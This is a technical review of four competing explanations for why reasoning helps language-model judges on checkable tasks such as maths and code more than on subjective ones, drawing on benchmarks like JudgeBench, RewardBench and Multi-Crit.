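# Competing explanations for why reasoning helps AI judges on checkable tasks

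## How AI judges work, and the four explanations

An AI judge is a language model that scores a response or picks the better of two. Companies and researchers use AI judges to rank chatbots, to pick the best of several draft answers and to supply rewards when training other models, because human judges are slow and expensive. The judge often writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This tends to make the verdict more accurate on mathematics and code, but it often changes little on questions of taste, tone or style, and sometimes makes the verdict worse.

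There are four competing explanations for that difference, and which one is right matters in practice because reasoning uses several times as much computation as giving a verdict alone. If reasoning does nothing for subjective judgements, the extra computation is wasted. But if it does help and the measurements fail to detect it, people who switch it off are losing accuracy without knowing it.

### What a judge does, and how to grade it

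*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, for example out of ten. Either prompt can also include a reference answer for the judge to compare against. Pairwise comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Single-answer grading scales better, but its scores are less stable when the judge model changes. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, adds list-wise judging, where the model ranks or selects from more than two candidates. A judge that only says "correct" or "incorrect" is called a verifier. Most of the experiments on reasoning use pairwise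 comparison.

Grading a judge requires a label for each pair that identifies the better answer. The judge's accuracy is the share of pairs on which its pick matches the label. For MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used no votes in *JudgeBench*. Each of their 350 pairs has one correct and one incorrect answer, identified by a known solution or a set of test programs. Disagreeing with a label is therefore an error on JudgeBench, but on MT-Bench the label may only reflect one voter's taste.

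Random picking gives 50% accuracy when ties are not allowed and about 33% when they are, so a raw percentage flatters the judge. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, computed both kappa and the rate of agreement with human labels for 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the human labels on MT-Bench, but its kappa was 0.51. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, which the 84.9% leaves out. An agreement rate of 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.70 if the chance level were a half, or 0.77 if it were a third.

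Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of answers that the same model had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. Claude-v1 did so 23.8% of the time, and favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. The usual remedy is to run the judge twice with the order swapped, and to count a win only when the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues treat contradictory verdicts as a tie. Tan and colleagues count them as an error, so a judge that guesses at random scores about 25%, because it has to be right twice, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero.

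Position bias persists in newer models. Norman and colleagues measure it as the distance between one half and the share of wins that go to the first answer. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset when the order of the answers was swapped. The bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and two competent pieces of writing would probably be close.

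A judge that changes its verdict when the order is swapped is not always guessing, though. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether models could tell a sound research design from a copy with a planted flaw, and models often chose correctly in only one of the two orders. A second model read the rationales for those correct choices and found that the more capable judges had identified the flaw in over 86% of them. So the strict rule marks some judges wrong on pairs where they had identified the flaw.

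### Reasoning before the verdict

"Reasoning" covers two techniques that work differently. The older one is to prompt a model, with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", to write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Zheng and colleagues adapted this for judges by telling GPT-4 to answer the question itself before grading. They tested the prompt on ten maths questions, showing the answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 6 with the new one, though the test was tiny. Oddly, GPT-4 could fail to grade an elementary problem correctly even though it solved the same problem when asked separately, because the answers it was shown misled it. Even with the new prompt, it often repeated the mistake it was supposed to catch.

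The newer technique is a thinking mode, a setting in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as it has been trained to do. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), putting seven worked examples in the prompt took 4.5 times as much computation as thinking mode and produced less than half the improvement.

Much of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024). The model attempts a problem, an automatic check decides whether the answer is correct, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate a solution, and the check covers only the result, not the steps that led to it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). For mathematics, the check compares the final answer with a known one; for code, it runs tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek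 drew 16 attempts at each question. It scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the correct attempts score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the group. Over the course of this training, accuracy on a well-known American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of reasoning grew much longer although no reward depended on length.

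All this depends on being able to check answers. DeepSeek's researchers write that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that checkable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality. The scores of DeepSeek's intermediate models are consistent with this. A round of training focused on reasoning raised the competition score from 59.0% to 74.0%, but results were mixed on two benchmarks meant to track what users prefer. AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8, while Arena-Hard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. Both rose sharply later, when DeepSeek added rewards based on preferences. These scores measure how well a model writes answers, which may not match how well it judges them.

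Some models can judge the same pairs with and without reasoning, which allows a fairly clean experiment. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a model that skips its reasoning when the user adds a flag or the developer inserts an empty thinking block. The reasoning gain is the model's accuracy with reasoning minus its accuracy without it. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this gain and found it was largest in mathematics and code. In the preference datasets it used to study the extra computation, a verdict with reasoning took 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as one without.

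Even so, "thinking on" can mean very different amounts of reasoning. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), average reasoning ranged from 33 tokens per call for a Claude model to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. The training also did not rely only on verifiable rewards, as the label RLVR suggests. In the early reasoning stages of Qwen3's training, Alibaba left out questions that were not easily verifiable, but a later stage also used a reward model trained on human preferences to score responses. The small Qwen3 models that Zhang and colleagues tested learned both thinking and non-thinking modes by imitating larger models.

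### What there is to reason about

A competition math problem is a checkable task because a fixed procedure can mark answers right or wrong. Suppose one response ends with 204 and the other with 210. A judge can reason through the problem itself, get 204 and pick the first response. It can also check each solution line by line until it finds an error. Either way, its reasoning can uncover a fact that determines which response is correct.

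Comparing two poems about a harbour in winter is a subjective task, because the only standard is which poem people prefer or how they rate them. The judge can still write at length about imagery and rhythm, and it can notice a cliché that a quick reading would miss, which might well help. But this reasoning doesn't produce a right answer to check the poems against, and a long analysis can lead the judge to give weight to something that readers don't care about.

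A legal opinion is partially checkable. If a client asks whether she can still sue a builder over a leaking roof, an AI judge can check that the opinion cites a real statute, gets the dates right and doesn't invent facts. Whether it was wise to advise a settlement is a matter of professional judgement. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, scores answers to case-analysis questions separately on the conclusion, the case facts, the reasoning and the statutes. To choose its AI judge, the researchers had three legal experts grade each answer in a sample, then picked the model whose scores followed the experts' most closely.

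These categories describe the pair of responses being compared at least as much as its topic. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should consider first whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then its style. By that ordering, two correct proofs of the same theorem are a subjective pair, even though the topic is mathematics. A benchmark's "maths" category can therefore contain both kinds of pair.

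### The four explanations

The solve-and-compare explanation is that reasoning lets the judge work out its own answer and compare it with the response. If so, reasoning should not help a judge grade poems, because a poem has no answer to work out. Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the closely related premise that if a model cannot reliably answer a question, it will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones.

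According to the training-transfer explanation, reasoning helps only where judging resembles the checkable problems on which the model learned to reason. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers of leading open models train reasoning on verifiable problem-solving and do not explicitly optimise judging. Developers can also train judging directly, as with the judges Li and colleagues describe, which were trained with RLVR to reward reasoning that ends in the correct verdict. If the training-transfer explanation is right, different training could enable reasoning to help models judge poems, which would be impossible if reasoning helped only by solving the problem, as the solve-and-compare explanation holds.

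According to the human-agreement explanation, reasoning may help with poems too, but inconsistent human labels shrink the measured gain. Suppose a random fifth of the labels favor the poem that most readers like less. Reasoning corrects ten verdicts in every hundred. Eight of these now match their label, and two that used to match a bad label no longer do, so a real gain of ten points is measured as six. Random noise like this can shrink a gain but cannot turn it into a loss, so a loss too large for chance would need some other cause.

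The benchmark-composition explanation is that benchmarks hold too few suitable subjective items to reveal a gain. If a benchmark has 100 such items and reasoning changes the verdict on 20 of them, chance alone will typically move the measured gain by four or five points in either direction. A true gain of three points would be too small to distinguish from chance.

| Explanation | Would count most for it | Would count most against it |
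|---|---|---|
| Solve-and-compare | With a correct reference answer in hand, the judge gains almost nothing from reasoning | Reasoning helps just as much on problems the judge cannot solve |
| Training-transfer | Training in subjective judging brings a gain there that training on maths and code did not | A model that learned to reason only on maths and code gains as much on subjective pairs |
| Human-agreement | The gain on subjective pairs rises with the level of agreement among people | The gain stays near zero on pairs where nearly everyone agrees |
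| Benchmark-composition | A large new set of suitable subjective pairs shows a clear gain | Such a set shows none |

If solve-and-compare or training-transfer is the full explanation, the gain on subjective tasks really is small. If the cause is human labels or the make-up of benchmarks, the gain may be real but undetected. Several of these explanations can hold at once. RLVR trains models to solve problems, so a judge that reasons by solving would be expected under both solve-and-compare and training-transfer, and a benchmark can have both few subjective items and noisy labels on them. Evidence for one explanation is therefore rarely evidence against the others, which is why a crossed experiment on partially checkable tasks would be so useful.

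### Headroom

Before accepting any of the four explanations, we have to rule out a simpler one based on headroom, which is the judge's error rate without reasoning. The reasoning gain equals the share of verdicts that reasoning corrects minus the share it spoils. The share it corrects cannot exceed the headroom, because reasoning can only correct verdicts that the judge would otherwise get wrong.

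The room for reasoning to improve a judge's accuracy can be very small. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in thinking in every model that had it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 96.4% on JudgeBench, so thinking could add at most 3.6 points. Zhang and colleagues found that, across model sizes, reasoning had less room to help as the non-reasoning judge improved. In individual cases, they found that reasoning helped when a verdict needed explicit verification, was redundant when surface cues already made the answer clear, and did harm when it introduced irrelevant considerations. Reasoning would also be redundant for a subjective pair where one answer is plainly better, so we could learn nothing about taste from the lack of a gain there.

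How researchers build benchmarks can also create a difference in headroom. Tan and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o answered correctly some of the time, so their checkable pairs are hard by design, at least for models of about that strength. If the subjective pairs in another benchmark are easier, a benefit that reasoning brings to hard tasks will look like a benefit specific to checkable ones.

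A fair comparison would therefore match checkable and subjective pairs on how often the judge gets them right without reasoning. This is hard because label noise accounts for part of the error rate on subjective pairs. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges in the study by Norman and colleagues scored between 79% and 85%, which appears to leave at least 15 points of room for improvement. But in the original MT-Bench data, when two people both expressed a preference, they agreed only 81% of the time, so much of that room may be out of reach for any judge. Keeping only the pairs on which people agree removes the noise, but those are probably also the pairs that a judge gets right without reasoning, which would again leave little room for improvement.

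## Comparisons of the same judge with and without reasoning

Zhang and colleagues measured the reasoning gain of three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters) on JudgeBench and two other sets of labelled pairs, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Each model has the same weights with thinking on and off, so its size and stored knowledge cannot account for a change in accuracy. RewardBench covers maths, code, chat and safety. In the safety pairs, the judge often has to decide whether a model should have refused a request. RewardBench 2 adds categories such as factual errors and precise instructions.

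Thinking raised overall accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7B model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4B model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8B model. On all three benchmarks, accuracy rose most in maths and code, while in safety and knowledge it rose little and sometimes fell.

The gain was 8.3 points in the smallest model, 4.5 in the middle one and 5.7 in the largest. Reasoning removed a net 28%, 25% and 32%, respectively, of the errors the models made without it. So within this narrow range of sizes, reasoning helped the larger models about as much as the smallest one, relative to the number of errors each made without it.

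### Gains by category

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* gives exact figures by category for Qwen3 models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on RewardBench, with every pair of responses shown in both orders. RewardBench's "Reasoning" category consists of maths and code.

| Category | 0.6B, off → on | 1.7B, off → on | 4B, off → on | Share of the 4B model's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
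| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 | 20% |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 47% |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 22% |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 | 83% |

Thinking helped more in the Reasoning category than in Chat Hard at every model size, although at 4B the difference was only 0.3 points. The paper's text nevertheless identifies Chat Hard as the category where thinking helps most. Chat Hard is also a poor test of taste, because it draws heavily on LLMBar, a set of pairs built around whether a response follows its instruction.

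Differences in room for improvement explain some of the pattern. The 4B model got 95.1% of the Chat pairs right without thinking, so it could gain at most 4.9 points there. Dividing the gain by the error rate makes the comparison fairer, and by that measure the 4B model's gains are still much larger on maths and code.

Headroom cannot explain the safety results, though. The 1.7B model got 28% of the safety pairs wrong both with and without thinking. Adding a safety rubric to the prompt, with thinking still off, raised its accuracy to 84.5%, so some of those errors were correctable. At 4B the rubric also beat thinking, by 95.3% to 87.7%, though it made the 0.6B model worse. The rubric probably helped the larger two models more than thinking did because they lacked information about which refusals the benchmark's creators considered correct, which a rubric could supply and longer thinking could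 not.

Thinking also made the 4B model less sensitive to the order of the answers on maths and code, where the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. On Chat it stayed at 95.3%. A verdict that flips with the order is right once and wrong once, so flips would account for about 12 of the 23 points of error on maths and code without thinking, and about 2 of the 4 points with it. This suggests that roughly half of the 19-point gain came from removing contradictory verdicts, though the estimate is imprecise because the researchers measured consistency on a sample of 1,000 pairs from the whole benchmark. It fits the idea that, without thinking, the judge had not worked out the answer on many of these pairs and chose a response on weak grounds, and that thinking gave it better grounds.

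### What reasoning costs

In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, thinking used 19.1 times as many tokens as the non-thinking mode at 1.7B, 6.3 times as many at 4B and 6.4 times as many at 8B. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports ratios of only 1.3 to 4.3, but it counts arithmetic operations rather than tokens. That count probably includes reading the question and both answers, which takes the same work in either mode. Reasoning is therefore expensive for someone who pays per generated token, but it may add much less to the total computation for someone judging long documents on their own hardware.

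A larger model without reasoning sometimes beats a smaller one with it, but there is no general rule. The 4B model without thinking scored 82.0%, while the 1.7B model with thinking scored 78.4%. But the 4B model with thinking beat the 8B model without it, using perhaps three times the computation. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests judges on the work of agents that operate a computer, found that a smaller model with more reasoning often beat a larger model with less, and at a lower cost.

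The alternative is to use reasoning only on the pairs that need it. Leaving the choice to the model doesn't work, because Qwen3 selected reasoning for more than 99% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained a router, a small network that turns reasoning on or off based on a numerical summary of the question and answers. They tested it on two judges built on Llama 3.1 8B, one of which had extra training in reasoning. Always using the reasoning judge gave 79.9% accuracy at 4.1 times the cost of never using it. The router reached 80.4% at about 2.5 times the cost, while choosing at random for about the same cost gave 73.0%. The text of a pair can therefore be used to predict whether reasoning will help, and on the pairs the router sent to the other judge, reasoning would not have improved accuracy on balance.

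### What the thinking switch changes

These experiments hold the weights constant, but turning thinking off changes more than the amount of reasoning, and it doesn't remove all reasoning. Zhang and colleagues still asked the non-thinking judge for a short explanation before its verdict. They therefore measured how much a long chain of reasoning improves on a short explanation, rather than on a verdict alone.

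Turning off a model's thinking mode does not always stop it from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied question answering rather than judging. With thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out inferences in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. This was less common on multiple-choice questions and least common on yes-or-no questions, so it may also be less common in a judge that only has to pick A or B. Across five models, a strict instruction to give only the answer cut accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points. If judges behave similarly, the gain measured by switching thinking mode on understates how much reasoning contributes in total.

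A harder problem is that the two modes were trained differently. A model's non-thinking mode might be weak at maths because its training included few short maths answers. Switching thinking on would then produce a large gain in maths, but part of that gain would come from the weak baseline rather than from anything about judging. The experiments can't separate these possibilities. They also rely heavily on one family of models, Qwen3. The Llama judge with reasoning scored 12.6 points higher than the one without, which suggests that the overall benefit isn't limited to Qwen3. However, the two Llama judges have different weights, so the difference between them may not come from reasoning alone.

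### Larger and newer judges

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, tested judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. Each judge applies one criterion at a time, such as clarity or creativity. Its accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match human labels, measured over 1,000 verdicts on open-ended tasks and 425 on reasoning tasks. InternVL3.5 can be run with thinking on or off, while the Qwen3-VL judges come as separate thinking and non-thinking models.

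| Judge | Open-ended tasks, off → on | Reasoning tasks, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 8B | 59.1 → 61.0 | 62.0 → 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 54.2 → 60.6 | 56.9 → 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 65.4 → 65.1 | 71.4 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.5 → 64.9 | 71.4 → 73.9 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that thinking helps small judges more than large ones, and helps more on reasoning tasks than on open-ended ones. The first conclusion looks right for these models. The evidence for the second comes mainly from Qwen3-VL 8B. If thinking changes a fifth of the verdicts, chance would typically move the gain on reasoning tasks by about two points, so most of the other differences are too small to interpret. Thinking hurt InternVL3.5 38B more on reasoning tasks than on open-ended ones.

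For this benchmark's reasoning tasks, the researchers kept only pairs in which both responses were correct or both were wrong, so a judge can't tell which response is better by solving the problem and comparing final answers. Reasoning still raised Qwen3-VL 8B's score on these tasks by 13.8 points, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by exposing faulty steps. This is evidence against the narrowest version of the solve-and-compare explanation, though solving a problem also makes it easier to spot a bad step in someone else's solution.

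The other feature is the quality of the labels. Three people labelled each comparison, and the researchers kept a label only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called it a tie. Thinking still didn't help the two large judges on open-ended tasks, where they were wrong about 35% of the time. Neither noisy labels nor a lack of room for improvement seems to explain this well. However, the sample is unusual because the researchers had discarded every pair on which three strong AI judges agreed, including many that a careful reading would have settled.

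Several 2026 studies vary how much a model reasons instead of switching reasoning off. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that more reasoning raised the open model GPT-OSS-120B's agreement with the reference grades from 0.72 to 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.840 both at its default setting and with about four times as much reasoning, while the cost of 200 gradings rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, but their effects on the score cancelled out. This suggests that additional reasoning eventually stops helping. It doesn't show that reasoning is useless to a strong judge of mathematics, because Gemini's default already included about 2,400 tokens of reasoning per proof.

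*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared low and medium reasoning effort in ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The judges marked answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect, and accuracy differed by 0.1 points between the two settings. But every judge had the correct answer in its prompt, so there was little left to work out. Most of the labels also came from the judges' own verdicts, because the majority verdict became an item's label when at least 90% of the configurations agreed on it. The comparison therefore had little chance of detecting a benefit from extra effort.

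More reasoning can also make a recent model worse. In *OSWorld-Pro*, judges from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family had to decide, among other things, whether a step towards an agent's goal was feasible. Greater reasoning effort generally lowered their feasibility scores, because the judges increasingly overestimated what was feasible. The best judge overall scored 61.9 on feasibility, against 91.6 for people. Human annotators agreed closely on these labels, with a kappa of about 0.85, so noisy labels are unlikely to explain the judges' errors, which seem to come from the reasoning itself.

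There is less evidence that reasoning helps on subjective pairs. On RewardBench's Chat pairs, thinking added 19 points for the 0.6B Qwen3 model and nearly 7 for the 1.7B model. Those pairs are easy, since the 4B model gets almost all of them right without thinking, so the gains may only mean that reasoning helps a weak judge notice an obvious difference. Qwen3-VL 8B gained 6.4 points with thinking on the open-ended tasks in *Multi-Crit*. But some of the criteria there concern factual errors and details visible in the image, which a judge can check, and the published averages don't separate these from creativity or clarity.

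*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) comes closest to showing directly that reasoning helps judges on tasks without checkable answers. In its comparison of judges based on Qwen3-8B, the reasoning versions were more accurate than the non-reasoning ones. However, the labels came from GPT-OSS-120B, a larger reasoning model, so the result shows only that reasoning made the small judge agree more with that model. People might not have agreed with either of them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found almost no correlation (0.08) between models' reasoning capability and their accuracy on human preferences in writing, but it compared different models rather than the same model with and without reasoning.

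### Why knowledge questions gain so little

The results in JudgeBench's knowledge category are hard to explain by dividing tasks only into checkable and subjective. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, this category contains 308 of the 620 pairs, all of them answers to college-level multiple-choice questions with known answers, in 14 subjects including physics, chemistry and law. The results for these pairs differ from those for the maths pairs, though they should be similar if being checkable were enough for reasoning to help.

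A likely reason is that a maths problem usually contains most of what a judge needs to solve it, while a question about law or anatomy depends on facts the judge may never have learned. Reasoning can help a judge combine facts, and may help it recall them, but can't supply facts it doesn't have.

The cases that Zhang and colleagues describe fit this account. In one, the judge compared two responses to a maths question about how many times 7 divides into the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without thinking, it preferred the response with the more detailed explanation, which missed the second factor of 7 in 49. With thinking, it calculated the correct answer, 8, and picked the other response. It needed only the question and a standard formula to do this.

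In another example, the options for a medical question included testing a patient's sense of vibration with a 128 Hz tuning fork. Without thinking, the judge picked the correct response, partly because that response committed to a single answer. With thinking, it wrongly decided that the tuning fork was the right option and chose the response that said so. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to irrelevant considerations, but it also looks like a failure of solve-and-compare, in which the judge worked out its own answer and rejected the correct response for disagreeing with it.

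When the model does know the relevant fact, it may not need to reason. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, one response attributed the red colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. The judge picked iron oxide both with and without reasoning. The researchers note that the two modes usually agree on factual recall, and they take this to mean that there is little room for improvement. But two runs of the same model have the same gaps in knowledge, so they can also give the same wrong verdict. Reasoning would therefore add little in a knowledge category, whether or not the model knows the facts.

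Missing facts can't fully explain why reasoning sometimes adds little on checkable tasks, however. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether judges notice that a clinical note has left something out. A judge told the complete note from the incomplete one 82.8% of the time with no reasoning and 81.3% with medium reasoning effort, a difference of less than one pair in a test of 38. In this task the judge can look for each fact in the note, so it has little to derive. In a small pilot it checked a list of 36 facts in about 190 tokens. The test is too small to rule out a modest gain, but it suggests that reasoning also adds little when the deciding fact is already in the text. The large gains in maths and code come from pairs where the model can establish the deciding fact but needs several steps to do so.

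On this view, the knowledge result is consistent with the solve-and-compare explanation, which predicts a gain only where reasoning helps the judge reach the right answer. It is also consistent with the training-transfer explanation, since training on maths and code rewards working things out more than recalling them. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether missing facts were the cause. One test would be to split the category, because reasoning should help more on physics questions that require a calculation than on law questions that depend on a single rule. Another test would be to have the judge answer the questions itself, with and without reasoning. If reasoning improves its own answers but not its judgments of other models' answers, something other than missing facts is limiting those judgments.

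## Correlations between solving a problem and judging it

If a judge works by solving the problem and comparing answers, it should do well on problems it can solve and badly on the rest. Several research groups have tested this by having models solve problems and also judge answers to the same problems. Models that are better at solving are also better at judging, but whether a model solves a particular problem doesn't reliably predict whether it judges an answer to that problem correctly.

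### Solving and judging on JudgeBench

JudgeBench has 154 pairs of answers to college exam questions, which test knowledge, 98 to logic puzzles, which test reasoning, 56 to competition maths problems and 42 to programming contest problems. It has no subjective questions. For each pair, Tan and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect answer from GPT-4o's repeated attempts at the same question. Since one model wrote both answers, a judge can't choose correctly just by recognising a better model's style. Automatic checks sometimes fail a correct answer because of its formatting, so a second model also marked the answers, and the researchers removed any on which the two methods disagreed.

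A judge scores on a pair if it picks the correct answer in both orders, or picks it in one and declares a tie in the other. The main prompt tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with this prompt and 50.9% with one that asked only for a verdict. With the main prompt, it gained nine points on maths and about six on knowledge and reasoning, but got one fewer pair right on code. The main prompt also gives the model room to reason in general, so this comparison can't separate the effect of solving the problem from that of writing more.

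Tan and colleagues then had four of the judges solve the questions themselves.

| Model (% solved / % judged correctly) | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 / 50.6 | 53.1 / 54.1 | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 / 62.3 | 62.2 / 66.3 | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 / 55.8 | 63.3 / 54.1 | 67.9 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
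| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 / 49.4 | 42.9 / 42.9 | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

Tan and colleagues almost certainly swapped Llama's solving scores for reasoning and maths by mistake. The 67.86% they report for reasoning is not a possible score on 98 reasoning items, but it matches 38 correct out of 56 maths items.

The four models rank in the same order for solving as for judging, and for three of them the two overall scores differ by two points or less. Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But the overall scores match partly because all four models judge maths better than they solve it and judge code worse than they solve it, and these gaps cancel out. The totals also don't show whether a model correctly judged the same questions it solved.

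A simple calculation, which Tan and colleagues don't make, gives a stricter test. Suppose a judge does nothing except solve the problem and compare answers, and that it solves a share *s* of the problems. On those, it picks the correct response in both orders. On the others, its own answer is wrong. If that answer matches the incorrect response, the judge picks that response and fails. If it matches neither response, the judge has to guess, and the best it can expect is to be right half the time, by guessing the same response in both orders. Its expected score therefore lies between

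s and s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the maths problems, so solve-and-compare predicts that it should score between 58.9% and 79.5% as a judge. It scored 75.0%. The other three models also fall within their predicted ranges on maths, and all four do on knowledge. This isn't strong evidence for solve-and-compare, because the ranges are wide and a judge that worked differently could easily score within them.

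A score below *s* is more informative because it means the judge got some pairs wrong even though it could solve the problems. All four models score below *s* on code, and Llama also does on reasoning. Claude solved 37 of the 42 programming problems but judged only 27 of the pairs correctly. Gemini judged 11 correctly, about what it would get by guessing.

This is probably because comparing programs is hard. In maths, a judge whose own answer is 204 only has to check whether each response ends with 204. Two correct programs can look completely different, so a judge that has written its own still has to work out what each response would do on inputs it hasn't seen. With only 42 pairs, chance typically moves each score by five to eight points, so GPT-4o's shortfall of six pairs may be luck. Claude's shortfall of ten and Gemini's of sixteen are harder to explain by chance.

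More reasoning seems to help with judging pairs of programs. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, judged 83% of the 42 code pairs correctly at its low effort setting and all of them at its high setting. On knowledge questions, its accuracy rose only from 63% to 68%. Tan and colleagues didn't have o3-mini solve the questions, so it may have become better at solving them, at comparing programs, or at both.

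A judge doesn't always need to write out a solution. Tan and colleagues tested five reward models, which score each response without writing anything first. They picked the correct maths response 64% to 84% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, since the models score each response separately and the order of the responses can't affect the result. On code, four of the five scored exactly 50%.

### Problems that a judge can solve but not judge

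In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared solving and judging problem by problem. They tested 12 models on pairs from MMLU-Pro (college exam questions, also used in JudgeBench), MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). On average, a model misjudged between 14% and 37% of the problems it had solved correctly.

One of these problems states that the point (4, 7) is on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1 and asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point on y = f(x). Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2 and the sum is 8 + 2 = 10. Qwen2.5-7B solved this correctly on its own, but as a judge it marked a response with the correct answer of 10 as wrong and praised one that had halved the 4 instead of doubling it and reached a sum of 4.

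Sun and colleagues don't report how often each model judged correctly on problems it had *not* solved, but the published figures also let us calculate this. If a model solves a share *s* of problems, judges a share *a* of those correctly and judges a share *j* of all problems correctly, its judging accuracy on the unsolved ones is (j − s·a)/(1 − s). The table gives the results for four models. The two "R1-distilled" models learned to write long chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

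| Judge (% judged correctly: solved / unsolved problems) | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66 / 57 | 66 / 68 | 56 / 49 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76 / 59 | 75 / 68 | 63 / 51 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 72 / 50 | 85 / 72 | 53 / 36 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 83 / 60 | 93 / 94 | 76 / 42 |

On MATH, these models all score far above 50% when judging problems they failed to solve. A judge that only solved each problem and compared answers would get all the solved problems right and at most about half of the unsolved ones, so the models must have some other way of finding the correct response. They might spot a faulty step, recognise the right method, or solve the problem on a second attempt with two candidate answers in front of them. The 94% comes from fewer than 50 problems, since that model solved 91% of the set.

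The results on exam and science questions are closer to what solve-and-compare predicts, especially for the two models trained to reason at length. On GPQA, the 32B reasoning model judged correctly on 76% of the problems it solved but only 42% of those it didn't, which is worse than guessing. This would happen if the model trusted its own wrong answer and picked the response that agreed with it. The ordinary 32B model had a much smaller gap, 63% against 51%. Training in reasoning may make judges depend more on their own solutions, though these models also differ in other ways.

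### Removing the effect of easy questions

Comparing a verifier's accuracy on solved and unsolved questions can be misleading when it marks one answer at a time. Questions that are easy for the verifier are usually easy for other models too, so the answers it marks are more likely to be correct. A verifier that tends to mark answers as correct will then do well on these questions without solving them.

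In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three weaker models answer 100 questions from each of 21 tasks, then had 11 other models mark the answers as correct or incorrect. On average, each of the 11 overstated the share of correct answers by between 11 and 22 percentage points.

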